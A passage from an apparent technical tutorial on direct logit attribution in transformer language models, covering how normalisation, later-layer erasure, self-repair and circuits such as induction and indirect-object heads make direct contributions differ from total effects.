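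Calculating the direct effect takes little compute because you don't have to rerun the layers. You subtract the write from the stored final state, normalise again and apply the unembedding. However, direct effects don't add up to the logit. In the example they sum to 0.345.

### Differentiating through the layer

A third treatment uses calculus to include the response of the divisor. Take RMSNorm with a gain of 1 and leave out ε, so that the output is y = x/ρ and dρ² = ‖x‖². The quotient rule gives

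∂yᵢ/∂xⱼ = δᵢⱼ/ρ − xᵢ(∂ρ/∂xⱼ)/ρ²

where δᵢⱼ is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. Since ∂ρ/∂xⱼ = xⱼ/(dρ), the matrix of all these derivatives, called the Jacobian, is

J = (1/ρ)(I − xxᵀ/‖x‖²)

The part in brackets removes any component along x. *Understanding and Improving Layer Normalization* (2019) derives the LayerNorm version, which has an extra term to remove the mean. *Observable Propagation* (2023) adds that the gradient's size is inversely proportional to the input's norm, so a given small write changes the output less when the residual stream has a large norm.

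The gradient attribution of a write c is the dot product of c with Jv. For Paris minus Rome, v is (1, 0) and Jv is (0.181, −0.136). The writes add up to x, so their attributions add up to

x · Jv = (1/ρ)(x · v − ‖x‖²(x · v)/‖x‖²) = 0

The sum is zero for every target and every input, because scaling the whole residual stream leaves the normalised output unchanged, so the derivative in that direction is zero. The table compares the treatments.

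| Component | Frozen scale | Gradient | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.283 | 0.045 | 0.064 |
| Head A | 0.849 | 0.543 | 0.849 |
| Head B | −0.283 | −0.453 | −0.416 |
| MLP layer | 0 | −0.136 | −0.151 |
| Sum | 0.849 | 0 | 0.345 |

The gradient approximates the direct effects of the embedding, head B and the MLP layer better than the frozen scale does. It is inaccurate for head A, because removing that head would change the state far too much for a derivative to describe. The gradient's attributions also sum to zero, so they can't be shares of the logit.

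*XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified this failure in methods that multiply a gradient by an input, and showed that their attributions approximately preserve the total only when ε is large. For RMSNorm, differentiating with ε included gives attributions that sum to ε/ρ² times the normalised score. If ε is 0.00001, that is less than a millionth of the score in the example.

Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight line from zero to the actual input, doesn't reliably solve the problem. Almost all of the change in the normalised output happens just after the line leaves zero, where the input first has a direction. *LibraGrad* (2024) proves that with any fixed number of evenly spaced steps, the computed result also goes to zero as ε shrinks.

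Researchers who use automatic differentiation can get frozen-scale contributions by having the software treat the divisor as a constant. *Playing the network backward* (2026) computes LayerNorm's mean and scale from a detached copy of the input, through which no gradient flows, to preserve the sum of the attributions.

*READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) argues that a contribution deserves no credit if it only lengthens the residual stream, because the logit stays the same. Freezing the scale gives it credit anyway. Suppose one component in our example wrote (1.5, 2), half of the final state (3, 4). With the scale frozen, it contributes 0.424 to the Paris minus Rome logit difference. But removing it leaves (1.5, 2), which normalises to the same vector as (3, 4), so the difference stays at 0.849.

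Giving this component no credit causes a different problem if a second component wrote the other half. Removing either one would change nothing, so neither would get credit for a difference they produced together. The frozen scale gives each of them half the credit. It is suited to measuring how the logit is made up, while the gradient is suited to predicting the effect of a small change.

Trędowicz and colleagues study VideoMamba, a video classifier that isn't a transformer but also passes its residual stream through a final normalisation. Using the gradient of that normalisation removes between 32% and 44% of the classifier's direction. They also find that a single gradient, taken at the final state, works poorly for early layers. The median block of layers moves the stream by 23.8% of its length, and the first block moves it by 97%.

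They average the gradient along the path that each block's write takes through the residual stream. Each block's contribution then equals the normalised score after the block minus the normalised score before it, so the contributions and the starting value add up to the whole logit. In our example, taking the components in the order of the table, the Paris minus Rome difference is 1.0 after the embedding, 1.372 after head A, 1.0 after head B and 0.849 after the MLP layer. Head A therefore gets 0.372, head B gets −0.372 and the MLP layer gets −0.151.

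These amounts depend on the order of the writes. If head B had written first, head A would get 1.0 and head B −1.0. Blocks have a natural order, but heads in the same layer write at the same time, so splitting a layer this way requires choosing an arbitrary order for its heads.

### How far the frozen scale is off in real models

Baroni and colleagues compared each attention head's frozen-scale contribution to the logit of the correct next token with its direct effect on that logit, for every head in GPT-2 Small, on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. The average gap was 49% of the average size of a direct effect (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%). On this measure, frozen-scale contributions only roughly estimate the effect of removing a head, even before later layers change their outputs in response.

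The error may be smaller for logit differences because, by the formula above, it grows with the remaining score from the other components. If removing a head shrinks the divisor by 1%, a remaining score of 18 changes by about 0.18, which is close to the largest contribution Gao and Gao found for any single head. A remaining difference of 3 changes by only 0.03. Baroni and colleagues measured single logits, so their 49% may not apply to differences.

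In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) removed one piece of the prompt at a time and measured how the logit difference between two possible answers changed in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. They split each change into a direct term, which keeps the original divisor, and an indirect term for the change in the divisor. The indirect term was between 6.0% and 16.2% as large as the direct term, and it had the opposite sign about half the time. This suggests that freezing the divisor adds noise more than it favours one answer. But removing text changes many components at once, so these percentages are weak evidence about any single head.

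### Neurons that act by changing the scale

Most components change the scale only as a side effect, but Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found neurons whose main effect is to change it. Earlier researchers had noticed neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 that had large output vectors but hardly affected any particular logit. Training penalises large weights, so these neurons were probably doing something useful. The researchers called them entropy neurons because activating them changes the entropy of the output, which measures how spread out the probabilities are.

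Stolfo and colleagues explained how entropy neurons work by decomposing GPT-2 Small's unembedding into 768 directions, ordered by how strongly each affects the logits. The effect drops almost to zero at around the 755th direction, so the last dozen or so form an effective null space, where even a large write barely affects any logit directly. Entropy neurons write almost entirely into this space. This increases the residual stream's norm, so the final normalisation divides by a larger number and the logits shrink together.

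If such a write makes the divisor 20% larger, a logit lead of 3 between two tokens falls to 2.5, and the leading token goes from about 20 times as likely as its rival to about 12 times. The order of the tokens hardly changes, but the prediction becomes less confident. DLA would give the neuron a contribution of almost zero to every token's logit and to every difference between logits.

To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured how much the model's loss changed, once with the scale allowed to change and once with it held fixed. The two results did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but they differed substantially for six entropy neurons. In some cases, the effect with a fixed scale was only a small fraction of the total effect. These neurons are in the last MLP layer, so no later component could have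 caused the difference.

One of the six, neuron 2378 in layer 11, matters most when text repeats. GPT-2 Small becomes very confident on the second copy of a passage because it can continue by copying the first. When Stolfo and colleagues capped the neuron's activation at its average on the first copy, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%. The neuron normally lowers the model's confidence, which raises the loss slightly when the model is right but reduces it a lot when the model would otherwise be confidently wrong. Stolfo and colleagues found similar neurons in other models, including LLaMA2 7B, which uses RMSNorm.

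A component with a zero in a DLA table can therefore still have a large influence on the probabilities. Researchers can find such cases in the last layer by recomputing the output with the normalisation scale free to change, or by measuring how much of a neuron's output vector lies in the null space. Changes in the scale can also make up for part of what a model loses when an earlier component is ablated, which is one form of self-repair.

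### Models without LayerNorm

Another option is to study a model without normalisation. Baroni and colleagues made such versions of all four sizes of GPT-2. They replaced the standard deviation in each LayerNorm with a fixed average, one layer at a time, because removing every LayerNorm at once would have broken the model. After each replacement, they trained the model a little further to let it adapt. The small version needed 300 training steps and the largest 800.

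With a constant divisor, frozen-scale contributions and direct effects are the same, and the measured error fell from 49% to 0%. A control model that had the same extra training but kept its LayerNorm had an error of 58%, so the training did not cause the drop.

The LayerNorm-free models also support the account of entropy neurons. Baroni and colleagues identified the same three neurons in the original GPT-2 Medium and in the version without LayerNorm. Replacing the neurons' activations with their averages increased the loss in the original but had no effect in the LayerNorm-free version.

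The change makes predictions somewhat worse. On text filtered to resemble the training data, loss was about 0.03 to 0.1 higher than in the best version that kept LayerNorm. The models also became overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, the average entropy of the predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53. On unfiltered text, the largest model's median loss was nearly normal, but its average loss was 130, compared with 2.4 for the original, because it was extremely confident and wrong on a few sequences.

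DLA gives exact direct effects in these models, but most people want to explain the originals. Baroni and colleagues advise caution in using these models as stand-ins, since the two have similar but not identical internals.

Some researchers train small models without normalisation from the start. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) does this for transformers that learn arithmetic and finds that MLP layers contribute 88% to 99% of the correct logit in modular addition. Versions trained with RMSNorm showed the same qualitative patterns with smaller differences between architectures.

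### Models that normalise each layer's output

In GPT-2 and Llama, each attention or MLP layer normalises its input and adds its output to the residual stream unchanged. Some newer models, such as OLMo-2 and OLMo-3 from the Allen Institute for AI, normalise the output before adding it. If the heads of an attention layer produce outputs a₁, a₂ and so on, which add up to a, then head h's write is

cₕ = γ′ ⊙ aₕ / r

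where γ′ is the gain of the output normalisation and r is the root mean square of a, the whole layer's output. DLA works as before if the analyst freezes r as well as the final scale.

Leaving out this step causes errors within a single prompt. Each layer has its own r and its own gain, so omitting them can change the ranking of heads in different layers. The heads' raw outputs also don't add up to what the layer writes, whereas the normalised ones do so exactly. Interpretability researchers do work on models of this kind. For example, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) uses OLMo-3 as the main model in its experiments on what a chat model responds to when it refuses a request.

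Output normalisation also makes heads in the same layer depend on one another. Suppose heads A and B are in a layer with output normalisation and a gain of 1, and produce (3, 0) and (−1, 2). Their sum is (2, 2), so r is 2 and their writes are (1.5, 0) and (−0.5, 1). Without head B, r would be 2.12 and head A's write would shrink to (1.41, 0), even though its own output before normalisation is unchanged. DLA with r frozen misses this interaction.

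### Soft-capped logits

A few models add a non-linear step after the unembedding. Google's Gemma 2 models replace each logit z with

z′ = c · tanh(z/c), with c = 30

which leaves small logits nearly unchanged and keeps all of them between −30 and 30. DLA contributions add up to z, before the cap, so they won't match the logits that the model returns. The check on the sum has to use the uncapped logits.

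The cap preserves the order of the tokens but changes the distances between their logits. Logits of 3 and 0 become 2.99 and 0. Adding 20 to both gives 23 and 20, which become 19.35 and 17.48, so the gap shrinks from 2.99 to 1.87. A component that adds the same positive amount to every logit can therefore lower the top token's probability, although it contributes nothing to any uncapped logit difference. Centring the unembedding is also no longer harmless, because it changes the logits that go into the cap.

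An analyst who wants contributions to the capped logit faces the same choice as with the final normalisation. Multiplying each contribution by z′/z, as measured in the run, gives numbers that sum to z′. Multiplying by the slope of the cap gives the effect of a small change. At a logit of 20 the ratio is 0.87 and the slope is 0.66, so the second method's contributions are about a quarter smaller. Both factors differ between tokens, so for a logit difference the analyst has to scale each token's contributions separately before subtracting.

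## Why a direct contribution is not a component's total effect

With the scale frozen, the contributions add up to the logit, but each one includes only what the component itself wrote. Later layers also read that output, and DLA counts whatever they compute from it as their contribution. A component's contribution can therefore be much larger or smaller than the change in the logit when you remove the component, and can even have the opposite sign.

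### Direct, indirect and total effect

Take one component at the position where the model makes its prediction. Let c be its write, e the sum of everything else in the residual stream when the next layers read it, and R(e + c) everything those layers add. The final state is

x = e + c + R(e + c)

Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, multiplies a sum of this form by the unembedding to get a direct term for the write and an indirect term for the later layers. The indirect term needs some care, because the later layers also respond to e and would add something even if c were absent. To find out what depends on c, we have to compare it with a replacement write c′. If v is the target direction and s the frozen scale, the replacement lowers the target by

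total effect = v · (c − c′) / s + v · [R(e + c) − R(e + c′)] / s

The first term is the direct effect and the second is the indirect effect. If c′ is zero, the direct effect equals the component's DLA contribution, v · c / s. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) derives this equality for a model with RMSNorm. Ablation measures the whole right-hand side, because the later layers run again on the changed stream, while DLA measures only the first term.

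In the Paris and Rome example, suppose head B is in a later layer than head A and reads what head A wrote. With the scale set to 1 again, Paris leads Rome by 3 and head A contributes 3 to that lead. If we remove head A, how much the lead changes depends on how head B's output changes.

| Head B's contribution without head A | Lead without head A | Direct effect of head A | Indirect effect | Total effect |
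|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (unchanged) | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | −4 | −1 |
| −4 | −3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

DLA gives head A the same contribution, 3, in every row because it uses only the unmodified run, which doesn't show what head B would have written if head A had written nothing.

### Measuring the direct effect by a late swap

An experiment can isolate a component's direct effect by changing its write after all later layers have finished. Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, do this for small chat models that answer multiple-choice questions in the role of a persona, such as a "good student" or an "Asian student". They pick questions that the model answers correctly with one persona and incorrectly with another, using prompts that differ only in the word that names the persona.

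To measure a layer's total effect, they copy its output from the correct run into the incorrect run and recompute the later layers. To measure the direct effect, they run the incorrect prompt as usual until just before the final normalisation, then subtract the layer's output from the residual stream and add its output from the correct run. The later layers have already run on the old output, so the change affects only the final normalisation and the unembedding. The indirect effect is the total effect minus the direct effect.

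McGrath and colleagues define the indirect effect through a separate intervention, which keeps the component's own output unchanged but sets the later components' outputs to what they would have been after the ablation. The two definitions give the same result when the scale is frozen, because the final state is a sum and the readout is linear. If the scale can change, as in Poonia and Jain's swap, the results can differ slightly.

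### How far apart the two can be

In the persona experiments, the first few MLP layers have large total effects, but only MLP layers near the end of the network have any direct effect. The early layers therefore act only through other components. Gema and colleagues describe one way an attention head can do this. The head's output may favour no particular answer until a later MLP layer converts it into a vector that does.

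A component can also have a large direct contribution but a small total effect. This is a particular risk in late layers, whose outputs tend to align more closely with the unembedding. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports that the later half of a model's layers has about twice the direct contribution of the earlier half. Yet removing the 16 top-ranked components from the later half changes 32% of predictions, compared with 29% for the earlier half.

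Direct and total effects can also have opposite signs. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) study how six Pythia models, all trained on the same data in the same order, choose the correct one of two names. They ablate heads that attend to the correct name and raise its logit, choosing enough heads to remove about 0.8 logits of direct contributions to its lead over the other name. Then they measure how far the lead actually falls.

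| Model size (parameters) | Contributions removed | Fall in the lead | Fall with selected later heads held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.46 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

In the three smallest models, the correct name's lead grows slightly after the ablation, even though every contribution to it from these heads was positive. For the last column, Gupta and colleagues repeated the ablation while holding selected later heads at their outputs from the unmodified run. In the two smallest models, the lead then falls by nearly the amount that DLA gives, so the ablated heads did contribute to the lead, but the later heads' response had hidden this. The match is looser in the other models. At 2.8 billion parameters,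 the fall is twice the contributions removed, partly because fixing a head's output also changes what the layers after it compute.

### The hidden comparison with zero

The DLA formula sets c′ to zero, so it compares each write with a write of zero. But a component may never write anything close to zero. Suppose head A writes (3, 0) on every prompt. It adds 3 to the Paris-minus-Rome logit difference after both "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The 3 belongs in both sums, but it reflects a fixed bias toward Paris and isn't evidence of how the model uses the landmark.

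A component's contribution can also be measured from a baseline other than zero. A mean baseline subtracts the component's average write over many inputs, so head A's contribution becomes zero and only departures from its usual behaviour count. The averages in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) come from 20,000 samples, with a separate average for each token position. A baseline from one other input, such as the Colosseum prompt, leaves only what distinguishes the two prompts, so the result depends on which input the analyst picks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) supports using these alternatives, because it notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral output for a component. However, contributions measured from the mean add up to the gap between this prompt's logit and the score of the average final state, not to the logit itself. They leave out a fixed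 preference for Paris, which is part of why the Paris logit is as high as it is.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put these baselines on a single scale. They pair each true statement with a false one that differs only in the fact it asserts, and ask the model for a verdict. For a neuron that carries part of the verdict, +1 on their scale is its activation on the original statement, −1 is its activation on the partner, and 0 is the midpoint. A replacement value r then has the position

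λ = 2(m − r) / Δ

where m is the midpoint and Δ is the partner's activation minus the original's. If the activations are 10 and 8, then m is 9, Δ is −2, and setting the neuron to zero puts it at −9. That is nine times as far from the midpoint as the partner's activation. Zero ablation removes far more than the difference between true and false here, and DLA does something similar. It credits the neuron for all 10 units of activation, although only 2 of them distinguish the statements.

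### A head whose contribution later heads erase

The best-documented case of a misleading contribution combines a constant write with erasure. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues suggested that some components might manage the model's memory by clearing information from the residual stream once later layers no longer use it. This would be useful because the stream has far fewer dimensions than the layers have neurons and head outputs. A component can clear information by reading it and writing its negative.

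Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found this behaviour in GELU-4L, a four-layer model with eight attention heads in layer 2 and a residual stream 512 numbers long. They measured how much of each component's write was still in the stream at later points, using what they call the projection ratio:

PR(a, b) = a · b / ‖b‖²

Here b is the component's write and a is the later residual stream. A ratio of 1 means the write is still fully present along its own direction, and 0 means none of it remains there. If head A writes (3, 0) and the stream is (3, 4), the ratio is 9/9 = 1. If a later head then writes (−2.7, 0), the stream becomes (0.3, 4) and the ratio falls to 0.1. The same formula can compare two writes, in which case a negative ratio means one component writes against the other.

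On 300 random samples of training data, the ratio for the output of head 2 in layer 0 (L0H2) was about 1 right after the head wrote it, stayed there through layer 1, and dropped close to 0 after the attention heads in layer 2. Six of the eight heads in layer 2 consistently wrote in the direction opposite to L0H2's output. Together they removed a median of 90.7% of that output. The middle half of cases ranged from 70% to 113%, so they sometimes removed more than L0H2 had written.

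The six heads might write the same vectors even if L0H2 had written nothing, so their opposite writes don't prove erasure. To test this, Janiak and colleagues subtracted L0H2's output from the input that the six heads use to compute their value vectors, and left it in place for the rest of the model. The projection ratio after layer 2's attention was then 0.91, compared with 0.12 in the normal run, so most of the erasure depends on the six heads reading L0H2's output. The ratio still fell further in later layers, so other components seem to take part as well.

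To see how this affects DLA, they took 30 more samples and compared how much L0H2 and the erasing heads contributed to the logit difference between the model's top two predictions at every position. For the erasing heads, they counted only the part of the output that depended on reading L0H2's write. The two contributions had a correlation of −0.702 and a best-fit slope of −0.613. At that slope, if L0H2 contributes 3.0 to a token's lead, the erasing heads remove about 1.84, leaving 1.16.

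The slope is smaller than the 90.7% might suggest, but the two figures measure different things. The projection ratio tracks L0H2's write along its own direction in the residual stream. The slope measures only the small part of that write that separates two particular tokens, where the erasing heads' output need not be an exact negative copy.

DLA's arithmetic is correct in this example. The table includes the erasing heads' negative contributions, and the total matches the model's logit difference. But the rows are misleading when read individually. L0H2 appears to promote a token and the six later heads appear to suppress it, when those heads are mostly removing what L0H2 wrote earlier.

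### Four prompts with a constant vote

Janiak and colleagues next tried to write prompts on which DLA would mislead. They searched for tokens whose unembedding vectors consistently line up with L0H2's output, then wrote a prompt for each token that it would naturally follow.

| Prompt | Top prediction | Runner-up | Model's logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" | " bottom" | " top" | 1.07 |
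| "I went to university at Michigan" | " State" | " University" | 1.89 |
| The start of a method in a Python class | " __" | " get" | 3.02 |
| "The church I go to is the Seventh-day Adventist" | " Church" | " church" | 0.94 |

On all four prompts, L0H2 makes a sizeable contribution to the top prediction's lead. When Janiak and colleagues replaced the head's input with 300 random passages of the same length, it still raised " bottom" relative to " top" by almost the same amount, though the passages had nothing to do with cupboards. Its contribution therefore doesn't show that the head has identified "bottom" as the alternative to "top" from the prompt. In the same test, the contributions of the other heads with the highest contributions on these prompts changed a great deal.

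The input swap and the cut route support different conclusions. Swapping the input shows that L0H2's contribution is constant, so it carries no information from the prompt. But a constant contribution could still survive to the end and act as a fixed bias towards " bottom", so the swap doesn't show that anything erases it. Cutting the route shows that later heads erase most of what L0H2 writes, but they could do the same to a head whose output depended closely on the prompt. A mean baseline would reveal the constant contribution even if we didn't know about the erasure.

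Janiak and colleagues conclude that L0H2 doesn't directly contribute to the four predictions. More precisely, it contributes a constant amount, most of which later heads tend to cancel. The experiments also don't establish that the head is unimportant, because neither test measures its total effect on the output. What the head writes stays in the residual stream through layer 1, where other components can use it before layer 2 removes it.

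It also helps to average over prompts with different correct answers, as Janiak and colleagues recommend. A constant preference for one token, like the one for " Sid" in the earlier example, then tends to cancel out.

The study covers one head in one small model, and Janiak and colleagues repeat that limit in their 2024 revision. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence of similar behaviour in larger models. It compares the writes of whole layers, attention and MLP together, on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer's write tends to partly oppose the previous layer's. The cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' writes averages about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite directions and 0 means unrelated ones. Independent random vectors in 4,096 dimensions would almost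 never have a similarity below −0.1.

Patrawala and colleagues also tested whether the later layer was responding to the earlier one. When they scaled up a layer's write in the next layer's input, the next layer opposed it more strongly, and when they scaled it down, the opposition weakened. The next layer reversed some directions almost completely and reinforced others. They did not find the pattern in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models. Their measurements concern directions in the residual stream, many of which may have little effect on any token's logit, so they don't measure how much of a typical DLA contribution later layers cancel.

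### Why ablation can understate a real contribution

A small drop after ablation can mean that a later component was already cancelling the contribution, or that one replaced it after it was removed. McGrath and colleagues illustrate the difference with a toy model in which the output is y = x + f, where x comes from an early component and f from a later one that can respond to it. In erasure, f is always −x, so x's contribution never reaches the output, which is zero with or without x. In self-repair, f is normally zero, so x's contribution does reach the output, but f supplies the missing amount whenever x is absent, and the output keeps its full value.

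McGrath and colleagues found both kinds of response in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a language model from DeepMind, on 1,209 prompts about facts. When they ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the top prediction. Late MLP layers that normally lowered that prediction's logit also lowered it less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, these responses made up for about 70% of its lost contribution. If such a layer contributes 2.0 to the answer's logit, ablating it might lower the logit by only 0.6. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so dropout can't explain the compensation.

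Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect in individual heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely across tokens. Sometimes the logit rose after they removed a head with a positive contribution. Part of the repair comes from the final normalisation, because removing a head tends to reduce the divisor. By their rough estimate, this makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect.

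Erasure can itself produce self-repair. In an example from Rushing and Nanda, an early component contributes x to the logit and a later one that depends on it contributes −0.7x. Ablating the first also removes the second's contribution, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. The other 0.7x counts as self-repair, even though no component has replaced the lost contribution.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that this accounts for self-repair more generally. As they gradually weakened the neurons carrying a true-or-false verdict, the effects of later neurons and other small parts changed roughly linearly. If those parts switched on only when the signal disappeared, their response should have stayed flat at first and then risen. Of the 81 later parts they examined in four models, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those opposed the verdict neurons' signal. These results suggest that the opposition was there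 before the ablation, which only released it. However, the evidence comes mainly from one task with a one-word answer, and Ahmad and colleagues chose parts whose output vectors had a recognisable link to words for truth or falsehood.

Running DLA before and after an ablation helps to separate these possibilities. If a later head's negative contribution shrinks towards zero, the head has stopped opposing the ablated component, while if its contribution goes from zero to positive, it has begun to help. Gupta and colleagues analysed GPT-2 XL this way after ablating ten heads that retrieve the correct name. The rest of the model compensated for 0.97 logits of the loss. Of this, 0.32 came from heads that normally suppress the predicted name and now suppressed it less, 0.51 came from all other heads and MLP layers, and almost all of the remaining 0.14 came from the final normalisation. The 0.51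 is a net figure, so it may combine reduced opposition from some components with new help from others.

### Why direct effects are still worth measuring

Measuring only total effects, meaning the change in output when a component is removed, can count the same contribution more than once. Suppose an early head contributes nothing directly to a logit, and a later head contributes 3 only because it reads what the early head wrote. Removing either head lowers the logit by 3, so their total effects add up to 6, even though the two heads together contributed only 3. Their direct effects are 0 and 3, which add up to the right amount and show which head wrote to the output.

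Direct effects also separate the different routes through the model. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) break the weight matrices of a small language model into thousands of simple pieces and trace how these affect one another. They use gradients, which normally combine every route from one piece to another. To isolate the direct route, they stop the gradient from flowing through any other piece. They argue that direct effects give the clearest picture of a piece's role in the model's algorithm. A direct effect can skip many layers, because what a piece writes stays in the residual stream until something removes it.

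Bushnaq and colleagues' method traces the prediction " her" in "The princess lost her crown" back through a chain of direct effects. The piece with the largest direct effect on " her" is in the attention layer nearest the output. It receives information from the position of " princess", where pieces in the first MLP layer respond to words associated with women. DLA covers only the last link in this chain. Ablating the attention piece changes the model's top prediction to " his", so in this case a large direct effect accompanies a large total effect. The chain also shows the first MLP layer's direct effect on a later piece, so it can include contributions that never reach the output directly. Bushnaq and colleagues caution that each link is a gradient taken on one prompt, and may not describe how the pieces interact when their activations change a lot.

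## Finding components that act only through later layers

A component whose contribution is close to zero can still be essential if later components rely on what it writes.

Elhage and colleagues describe three ways one head can affect a later one, which they call Q-, K- and V-composition. The earlier head's output changes where the later head attends if it enters that head's query or key, and changes what the later head copies if it enters the value.

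A component can also affect the output through a later MLP layer, and an MLP layer can do so through any layer after it. When Wang and colleagues replaced the output of GPT-2 small's first MLP layer with its average, the model scored the wrong name above the correct one in sentences like the one about John, Mary and the milk. Yet in the TransformerLens tutorial, nearly all of the correct name's lead comes directly from attention layers. The first MLP layer must therefore contribute to that lead mostly through later layers that use its output.

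### The induction circuit

An induction head continues repeated text by copying, but it can't do this alone. Suppose a model reads "Mary Smith met Mary" and should predict " Smith". At the second "Mary", the induction head has to find the token that followed the first one. That token is " Smith", and nothing about " Smith" itself shows that "Mary" came before it. A head in an earlier layer supplies this information:

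1. At " Smith", a previous-token head attends one position back and writes a vector that identifies "Mary".
2. At the second "Mary", the induction head computes a query that matches any key identifying "Mary".
3. The induction head's key at " Smith" includes the previous-token head's write, so the query matches it and the induction head attends to " Smith".
4. The induction head copies " Smith", which raises that token's logit.

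Suppose the match gives " Smith" an attention score of 4, while the start token and the other three words get 0. Softmax then puts e⁴/(e⁴ + 4), or 93%, of the attention on " Smith". If full attention would add 5 to the logit for " Smith", the induction head contributes 4.66. Without the previous-token head, all five scores are 0, so the weight on " Smith" drops to 20% and the contribution to 1. The previous-token head therefore has a total effect of 3.66 and a direct effect of zero.

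DLA attributes the full 4.66 to the induction head. The previous-token head also has a row in the DLA table because it runs at the second "Mary" too, but the circuit doesn't use its output there, which identifies " met".

In the small models Elhage and colleagues studied, an induction head that finds no match attends to the start of the text and does nothing, so removing the previous-token head could eliminate almost all of the induction head's contribution.

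Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, recovered the same structure automatically. They translate small trained transformers into programs in a version of RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror attention and MLP layers. In their program for copying a string without repeated tokens, one variable stores the preceding token at each position. Another finds the position where the stored token matches the current one and retrieves the token there. Only the retrieved token and a constant that favours ending the string feed into the logits.

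### The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues studied a larger circuit, which picks the recipient's name in sentences about giving. "John" appears twice, first beside "Mary" and again as the giver, so the model should answer "Mary". Over 100,000 examples, the correct name's logit is on average 3.56 higher than the repeated name's, and it is higher in 99.3% of them. Researchers still use the task as a test case, for example in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), partly because the answer is a single token and easy to score.

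To trace the circuit, Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, which measures how much one head (the sender) affects the output through a chosen route. The route ends at a receiver, such as another head's query or the final residual stream. The method needs a second prompt, which here has the same wording except that it uses three unrelated names, so no name repeats.

1. Run the model on both prompts and save the activations.
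2. Run the original prompt again, but give the sender its output from the second prompt and hold all other heads at their original outputs. Let the MLP layers and normalisation respond.
3. Record the value that the receiver takes in this run.
4. Run the original prompt once more with the recorded value in the receiver, and let everything after it respond.

The fall in the logit difference, averaged over more than 200 pairs of prompts, measures the route's importance. If the receiver is the final residual stream, the result resembles a DLA contribution, but it compares what the head writes with what it writes on another prompt rather than with zero. It also includes the effects of routes through MLP layers and of changes in the normalisation scale.

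Wang and colleagues started at the logits and worked backwards. Patching L9H6, L9H9 or L10H0 greatly reduced the correct name's lead. These heads, called name movers, put an average of 59% of their attention on the correct name and copy it. The negative name movers, L10H7 and L11H10, also attend to names but lower their logits. Patching either one increased the lead. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model less confident, which would avoid a large loss when it is wrong.

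To find out why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John", researchers patched routes into their queries. They found four heads in layers 7 and 8, called S-inhibition heads after the subject, "John". These heads attend from the last position to the second "John" and write information that steers the name movers away from the first "John".

Patching routes into the values of the S-inhibition heads identified earlier heads at the second "John". Duplicate-token heads attend from there to the first "John", while induction heads attend to the token just after it. The induction heads depend on previous-token heads, as in the two-head circuit, but here the induction heads' output mainly indicates the position of the first "John" rather than predicting the token that followed it.

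The last column of the table gives the correct name's lead after removing each class from the circuit, with all heads outside the circuit replaced by their averages. The intact circuit has a lead of 2.62 in these results, although Wang and colleagues report about 3.1 in their main comparison.

| Heads | Where they act | DLA at the last position | Lead without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers: L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | Last position | Large, positive | 2.11 |
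| Negative name movers: L10H7, L11H10 | Last position | Large, negative | 4.07 |
| S-inhibition: L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | Last position | Small | 0.24 |
| Duplicate-token: L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | Second "John" | Misses their work | 0.60 |
| Induction: L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | Second "John" | Misses their work | 0.97 |
| Previous-token: L2H2, L4H11 | After the first "John" | Misses their work | 1.31 |

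Removing the name movers, which have the largest positive contributions, lowers the lead much less than removing the S-inhibition heads. One reason is that the circuit includes eight backup name movers, which take over when the main ones are missing. In the full model, removing all three name movers lowers the lead by only 5%.

Wang and colleagues reversed the model's answer by replacing the outputs of the four S-inhibition heads with outputs from altered prompts. Reversing the information about where the first "John" stands changed the lead from 3.55 to −0.99. Also reversing the information about which name it is lowered the lead to −3.16. The name movers now attended to "John" and copied it. Running DLA before and after the replacement would show the name movers' contributions switching from "Mary" to "John", but not that the S-inhibition heads had caused the switch.

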